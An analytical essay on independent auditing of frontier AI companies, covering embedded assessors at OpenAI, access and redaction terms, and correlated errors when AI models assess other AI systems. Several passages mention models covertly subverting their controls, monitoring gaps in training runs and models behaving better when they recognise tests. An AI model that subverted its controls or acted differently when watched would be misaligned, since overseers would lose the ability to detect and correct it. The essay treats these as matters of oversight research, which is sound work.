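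The order of the deadlines creates another difficulty, because each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place. An auditor who arrives early could warn the company that a planned standard is too weak. But an auditor who helps write the standards and later judges whether they work faces a self-review threat. Desai gives a similar case as an example of doubtful objectivity.

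The companies have no set date for finishing an audit, and their commitments remain voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies "have to self-police". A government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the companies to agree on the deadlines. This gives someone in government a reason to ask in January whether the companies have hired the auditors, but the task force has no penalty to impose if they haven't.

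### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR and Transluce were mentioned earlier in connection with AEF-1. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which AI models covertly work against their developers. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

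| Assessor | What it examines | How far its view extends |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | One training run, the largest of its kind so far |
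| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of model behaviour catch deception and similar faults | Selected tests and a handful of models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months, the longest project whose length has been published. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. METR has reached a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

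Goodfire least fits the description of an independent assessor. Its main readers are the OpenAI researchers who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. Hiring an outside specialist to find faults is legitimate and may make OpenAI's models safer, but in ISO/IEC's terms it would count as self-assessment if OpenAI controls the work. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though it may reasonably expect another offer.

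Apollo Research has a milder version of the same problem. It has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, and now it will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. Earlier work makes a team quicker and better at spotting what has changed, but it also gives the team friends at the company and past conclusions to defend.

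### What "employee-like" came to mean

OpenAI gives assessors far more access than outsiders usually get. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says they have access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training).

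Transluce's access still falls short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Transluce's staff can use at least one model that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. They can also see many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They must ask OpenAI for anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

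That last right matters a good deal because a company faces no consequences for a refusal nobody hears about. A published list of refusals could be embarrassing, especially if it includes something an ordinary employee can open. However, assessors can only ask for records they know or suspect exist, so the list may not cover everything the company withholds.

Employees could fill that gap, but assessors have limited access to them. According to NPR, OpenAI must approve the employees to whom Apollo Research may talk. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to them and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

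OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. All of this may be true, and a company has good reason to be cautious when it first gives outsiders access to its most valuable secrets. Even so, the rule on unapproved conversations seems badly designed. An employee giving a routine explanation of the training code loses little if OpenAI hears about the conversation, but one who thinks a manager has ignored a warning may decide not to speak to the assessors.

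The timing made this worse, because OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety, and they said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak and Transluce agree on the central point, though Korbak is not a neutral witness because he is a former employee in a dispute with the company.

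Mowshowitz reaches a similar verdict, though more warmly. OpenAI chose four credible partners for useful work that nobody forced it to commission, but it still has not done what its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would. OpenAI presents the programme as its way of meeting the White House accord and does not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord defines so little that the programme looks generous by comparison.

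### Narrow questions and open ones

Korbak's objection is that auditors with employee-level access would differ in kind from people "hired to do a specific job". There is a respectable case for the specific job. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the proposed method is to take a developer's safety claims and try to verify or refute them. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will test four:

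1. Training did not reward models for subverting their controls.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Claims like these make an assessment easier to judge. If the assessors find one attempt at subversion in the records of internal use, the third claim is false, and nobody can dismiss that as a matter of opinion. A team told to "look around for anything worrying" might spend four months without finding anything that others could check.

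A weakness of checking a list of claims is that nobody examines what the list leaves out. Suppose that OpenAI's models had never tried to subvert anything, but its engineers regularly switched off a monitor because it slowed their work. An ordinary employee would probably know about this serious problem, but the assessors could still uphold all four claims, depending on how they read the fourth.

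METR's agreement is a compromise between the two approaches. OpenAI and METR agree on which training run METR examines and which records it gets, but within those limits METR sets its own priorities and changes them as it learns more. The choice of run matters less than it might, because the largest run is an obvious choice, which leaves OpenAI little room to offer a flattering example.

### Money, staff and disputes

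Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and lends them devices and a workspace.

OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to know who is reading its source code, but it is stranger for it to vet its own assessors for conflicts of interest. The public should worry about conflicts that make an assessor too friendly to the company, and OpenAI has little reason to object to those. It has more reason to notice that a candidate once criticised it. Transluce could guard against this by publishing the number of people OpenAI rejected, as it will for refused requests for access.

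OpenAI's protocols for the four assessments also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. AEF-1's checklist does not cover cooling-off periods. Their effect depends on their length and on whether they apply to moves both to and from the company. A one-year ban on assessors joining OpenAI, for example, would not stop someone from assessing the company a month after leaving it.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a concern straight to the committee. This procedure is close to what the AI Evaluator Forum asked for, and it lets assessors bypass managers who may be responsible for the problem. But the final stage is still part of OpenAI's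 own governance, and nobody outside can overrule the committee.

### What the public gets to read

Each assessor can publish findings, but OpenAI sees the reports first. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The restriction on internal models makes embedded assessment much less valuable to outsiders. Suppose Transluce tested how often two models hide failures, and found that the released model did so in 2 of 100 trials and the internal one in 20. The public report could include only the first figure, and a reader might conclude that OpenAI's models rarely hide failures. The board's committee, which has power over the company, would see both figures because Transluce will give it the complete version, but customers,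 legislators and other researchers would not.

Apollo Research negotiated somewhat different terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

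Apollo Research also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. The rule has a sound reason, since people misremember and casual remarks are poor evidence of how a company trains its models, whereas OpenAI would have to answer for a signed statement that proved false. But OpenAI will be least willing to sign the statements that harm it most. Apollo Research may disclose that OpenAI declined, so readers can at least know that something is missing.

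Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its own work "meta-transparency", and treats it as essential. This right guards against the misuse seen at HireVue, where a press release presented a narrow audit as a general endorsement, but it can't replace missing evidence. Readers who see the sentence "redactions materially affected this conclusion" in a report know not to rely on the conclusion, but they can't find out what the right one would be.

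### How Anthropic's terms compare

The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

| | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Eleven weeks |
| Payment | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None; Anthropic gave free use of its models |
| What the company may redact | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Any non-public information |
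| What the assessor may say about redactions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions | That they occurred, and whether the findings depended on them |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's publication terms are nearly the same, and both are looser than those in the Forum's letter. Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact. The Transluce and Apollo Research reports from OpenAI are not out yet, so it is not known how much OpenAI will redact under its similar right.

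An earlier exercise gave the companies even more control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what could be published, and METR then wrote the public version. An assessor's right to publish a list of refusals is an improvement on this arrangement.

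### Why work inside at all

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough.

A company's own staff use its models long before the public does. A model that behaves badly at that stage might interfere with the training of its successor, and a test shortly before release would come too late to prevent that. Apollo Research argues that no final test could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

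The second reason is that a company's procedures can be faulty. It may have an excellent monitor that covers only some of its models, or an alarm that nobody responds to. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported such a fault. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks with deep access to OpenAI's systems and found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Testing the finished model would not have revealed this gap. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

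The third reason is evaluation awareness. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Records of a model's ordinary work are harder for the model to manipulate, and only the company has them.

Apollo Research is enthusiastic about embedded work and would benefit from more of it, but the monitoring gap is strong evidence for its argument. Outsiders found this specific, consequential fault only because they were let in. The *Frontier Risk Report* complicates the case a little, because companies can share internal models and records with an outsider who is not embedded, and some of the benefit comes from the records alone. Assessors do seem to need to be present to ask a follow-up question the same afternoon, and to notice that two employees describe the same procedure differently. OpenAI's present rules on conversations will allow them only part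 of that.

### The price of being a guest

An embedded assessor depends on the host for almost everything, which can create pressure that nobody intends, as the Transluce pilot shows. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not finalised the details. The six weeks end in mid-January, so Transluce will probably be writing its verdict on OpenAI's tests while negotiating with OpenAI over how much it may see next time. Accountants would call this both a self-interest threat and an intimidation threat, and refusing payment does not remove either. Signing the terms of the second assessment before the first report is due would help considerably.

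Familiarity is harder to measure. Four months in one building is long enough to make friends, and an assessor who has watched engineers struggle honestly with a problem may be slow to call the result inadequate. A short visit carries the opposite risk, because assessors depend on what their hosts choose to explain. Six weeks is little time to learn how a frontier company works, choose what to examine and write it up. The short visit looks like the greater danger in these first pilots, though that would change if the same teams were still there in three years.

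If only a few approved organisations can see the evidence, other researchers cannot check their work, and a company may feel that it has done enough. The Forum, in its letter, and Transluce, in its announcement, both insist that embedded assessment should add to public research and disclosure, not replace them. Apollo Research adds that the effort could also achieve little if the findings carry no weight when a company decides whether to continue training or release a model. The published terms for Transluce and Apollo Research do not oblige OpenAI to delay anything because of what the assessors find.

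There is some early evidence that outside assessors can remain frank. Transluce announced in its first post that it had not received the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised, and Apollo Research published the restrictions on its conversations, which is how NPR came to report them. However, it is easier to criticise the terms of an assessment than the company's work, so the assessors' reports will be better evidence of whether they are frank.

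### Would a law do better?

Several of these weaknesses arise because companies admit outside assessors voluntarily. A company can choose its assessor, limit what the assessor sees and decline to invite it again. A law requiring access could let someone other than the company choose the assessor, as Gujarat did for its factories, entitle a qualified assessor to the records it needs, and penalise companies that refuse.

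The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want conditions like theirs to be standardised, codified and enforced. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the accord also leaves room for this in the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, described the accord to reporters as a start.

Congress was not close to passing an AI law when the companies signed. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reported on 30 September that Trump still opposed legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. State legislatures were passing laws, but mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.

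Trump also raised a practical objection, telling reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. This difficulty is real and affects who is competent to assess the models and how long they need, but it isn't a reason to make assessment voluntary. The three-week exercise at OpenAI suggests that a small, skilled team can find something important quite quickly if the company gives it access.

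Writing the accord into law as it stands would force companies to hire an external auditor, but each could choose a lenient one because the accord sets no rules on independence. New York's hiring law shows how easily companies can satisfy or avoid a loosely defined duty. A better starting point would be the requirements Desai identifies as missing: minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, published methods, and a separate body that reviews the quality of assessments. Desai also argues that the best teams would combine people who understand how models behave with people trained to examine an organisation's controls and evidence. Few of the organisations now working inside AI companies began as auditors, and most auditors would not be able to read a training log.

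Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that reducing the risks of AI requires "robust legal liability" as well as regulation. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, so a lawsuit may produce evidence that no invited assessor was free to publish. That evidence would come only after the harm and cover only the events in dispute. But the threat of a lawsuit could make companies more willing to have an assessor find faults first, unless their lawyers conclude, as some of Cathy O'Neil's prospective clients did, that it is safer not to know.

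## When the assessor is itself an AI system

Assessors increasingly delegate part of their work to AI models. A hospital's triage tool may produce tens of thousands of recommendations a year, each with an explanation, and a language model can read them all overnight. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note that models already grade test answers and monitor how other models behave in use, because they are cheap, fast and available in quantity. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) report that corporate auditors have begun to use AI agents to check entire sets of records instead of samples.

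An AI model has no financial stake in an assessment, so rules on money and employment apply only to the people who run it. But it may have the same blind spots as the system it examines. Suppose the language model that writes the triage tool's explanations tends to overlook unusual heart attacks, and the assessor checks the explanations with a model from the same company. The second model may accept a bad explanation for the same reason that the first one produced it, so even an honest assessor with no ties to the vendor could pass a dangerous tool.

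METR's November assessment of Anthropic raises a mild version of this problem, because METR had free access to Anthropic's own models and used them to analyse data. The assessment was about the pace of the company's research, so a shared blind spot probably mattered less than it would in a test of how those models behave.

### How often both miss a fault

Suppose the triage tool has a built-in check for wrong recommendations, and an AI assessor looks for them afterwards. The check misses a share pA of all wrong recommendations, and the assessor misses a share pB. The share that both miss depends on how much their misses overlap.

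Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The standard deviation is then √(pA(1 − pA)) for the check and √(pB(1 − pB)) for the assessor. The covariance of the two is the chance that both miss, minus pA × pB. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, and rearranging gives:

P(both miss) = pA × pB + r × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If both miss rates are 0.1, the square root is 0.09. Out of 1,000 faults, the built-in check then misses 100, and the last column shows how many of those the assessor catches.

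| Correlation r | Chance that both miss | Caught by the assessor, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0 |

In all three cases, an ordinary test would show that the assessor catches 90% of faults, but not whether it catches any of the faults that matter most, the ones the tool has already missed.

Adding more assessors of the same kind doesn't help much. If every pair has the same correlation r, n assessors provide as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. When r is 0.5, nine assessors provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

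### Grading independence on three scales

In a proposal published in September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that independence should be graded instead of treated as a yes-or-no matter. Their three scales cover who controls the assessor, which technical components the assessor shares with the assessed system, and who could have tampered with the evidence.

| Grade | Control | Shared components | Evidence |
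|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, safeguards, software tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the assessed party pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that nobody can alter later without detection |
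| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | No shared AI component, plus checks by ordinary software | Records from protected hardware, which also guards against fabrication at the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If either side withholds what its system is built on, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1, because "unknown is not independent". The assessor must also state what each record covers, since even a genuine log can be incomplete. A named person must sign the final opinion.

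Suppose the triage vendor pays an outside firm, which reads the vendor's own logs with a model of undisclosed origin. The grades on the three scales are 2, 1 and 1, so the overall grade is 1. If a regulator appointed and paid the firm instead, the first grade would rise to 3, but the overall grade would stay at 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that New York's Local Law 144 and ISO/IEC 42006 address only the first scale. AEF-1's conditions on financial control and staff ties also address only that scale.

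Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate from their model that an outside firm using the assessed system's own model family would find and report 8.9% of the missed faults of the hardest kind to detect, while an internal team with different models and better evidence would find and report 51.6%. They make clear that they chose the inputs themselves, so these figures illustrate their argument but are not evidence for it. The calculation counts against their rule of taking the lowest grade as the overall grade. The internal team gets an overall grade of 1, yet it does better than an assessor with a 2 on every scale, who would find 45.8%. Readers therefore need all three grades, which the proposal requires assessors to publish.

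### Do AI judges favour models like themselves?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions and had nine models judge the answers without an answer key. They also used a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure how similar the models' mistakes were. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for each model's accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

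An AI judge may give high scores to models from its own family because it favours them or because their answers are good. To separate these explanations, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges from four model families made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge of that family than from the other three. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges found their own family's wording much easier to predict, and allowing for this removed 61% of the effect. The judges were also unreliable, since swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

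There is good evidence that models favour their own answers less than earlier studies suggested. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that models judging answers often choose their own wrong ones because they can't tell which answer is right. They repeated four earlier studies and added a control in which the judge saw another model's wrong answer in place of its own. In one reading test, a Qwen model gave its own wrong answers 30% support on average, and other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more. Across all the experiments, this uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and roughly half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

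*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly found that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified because their answers were better, and that harmful bias persisted mainly where the judge itself did the task badly. It also found that the bias fell when the judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this when they applied their control.

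Self-preference therefore looks like a smaller problem than early studies suggested. This is only partly reassuring for an assessor, because a judge that cannot detect a wrong answer will pass it regardless of its source.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, and they aren't limited to models from the same company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did pairs of accurate models. Goel and colleagues also found, among 130 models, that mistakes become more similar as accuracy rises. If this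 trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to notice the ones that remain.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on hiring. They had 20 models rate how well real CVs fitted job descriptions, and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. An auditor who rechecked one firm's rejections with another company's model might well agree with many of them.

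Newer experiments suggest that choosing a different model family helps less than one would hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. The nine models together were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings, but the models still agreed far too often to count as independent judges.

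Three other 2026 studies compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mixture of questions. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used both the models' written answers and their internal signals. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) compared 405 pairs.

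| Study | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The last study's reversed result was no longer statistically significant after it allowed for differences in the models' abilities.

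These results weaken the case for the second scale in Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposal. In their calculation, they assume that 70% of an assessor's misses have a shared cause if it uses a different version of the same model, and 46% if it uses a different vendor's model. The measured gap between model families is much smaller. A list of components is easy to check but seems a poor guide to whether two models will miss the same faults.

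### Would a different model help?

An AI assessor can help with particular weaknesses. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model check a Qwen model's judgements on questions that contained misleading cues. Another Qwen model raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% when the cue was an appeal to authority, but an OpenAI model did better on three of the four kinds of cue. The best checker depended on the kind of cue, so an assessor would need to know which weakness to look for.

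The formula shows that choosing a less similar assessor may not help if it misses more faults. Suppose the assessor with a miss rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 is replaced by a model that lowers the correlation to 0.3 but misses 20% of faults. The chance that both miss is then 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.056, slightly higher than before. A model with a miss rate of 0.05 would reduce it to about 0.038 even if the correlation stayed at 0.5. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading their internal signals, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

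Some checks don't require an AI assessor. Ordinary software can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios, and it shares no training data with the tool. But it can't judge whether an AI system's explanation would mislead a nurse.

### Human samples and planted faults

Where a judgement is necessary, people can check a random sample of the AI assessor's work, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate how often an AI judge is right, and corrects the overall result accordingly. Suppose an AI assessor flags 8% of a triage tool's explanations as misleading. In the human-labelled sample, it flags 70% of the misleading explanations and 2% of the good ones. The true share x then satisfies 0.70x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.08, so about 8.8% are misleading.

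The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify the misleading explanations that the assessor passed. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. That limit is likely to matter for frontier models, since few assessors have a stronger model than the one they are assessing.

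Planted faults can directly measure how often an AI assessor misses the same errors as the system it assesses. The assessor's staff insert known errors into the records, note which ones the assessed system misses, and count how many of those the AI assessor catches. They should also include some clean records, because an assessor that flags everything would catch every fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, but have not yet run, an experiment of this kind with AI assessors at each grade of shared components, to replace their assumed figures with measured ones. The method's main weakness is that people can plant only the faults they think of. A model that recognises a test may also search more carefully than usual.

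Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The assessor asks two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must both be wrong about one of them. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false, but the check could prove errors in only 2% to 11%. It cannot detect a mistake when both models accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

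### Are there enough separate models?

A sceptic could object that grading shared components is pointless because hardly any models are truly separate. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for assessment, but warns that the bias may persist because companies train on overlapping data. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public information connecting the two. This result supports the rule on undisclosed components, but also suggests that the rule would apply to most commercial models.

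Every available model may miss some of the same faults. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed on the same 17. A few of these failures could be due to errors in the answer key or the automatic marking, and stronger models have appeared since June. But a vote among the 67 models could not have produced the expected answer to any of the 17 problems.

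The objection is a good reason not to treat a second model's agreement as confirmation, but the second model is still useful. At a correlation of 0.5, it catches 45 of the 100 faults that the first system missed, and it costs little to run. People's judgments are more independent of one another than the models' are, though not fully independent. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent judges, while the nine models were worth little more than two. A sensible assessor would therefore spend some of the limited human review time on cases that the AI assessor passed, because reviewing only the flagged cases would not reveal the faults that both systems missed.
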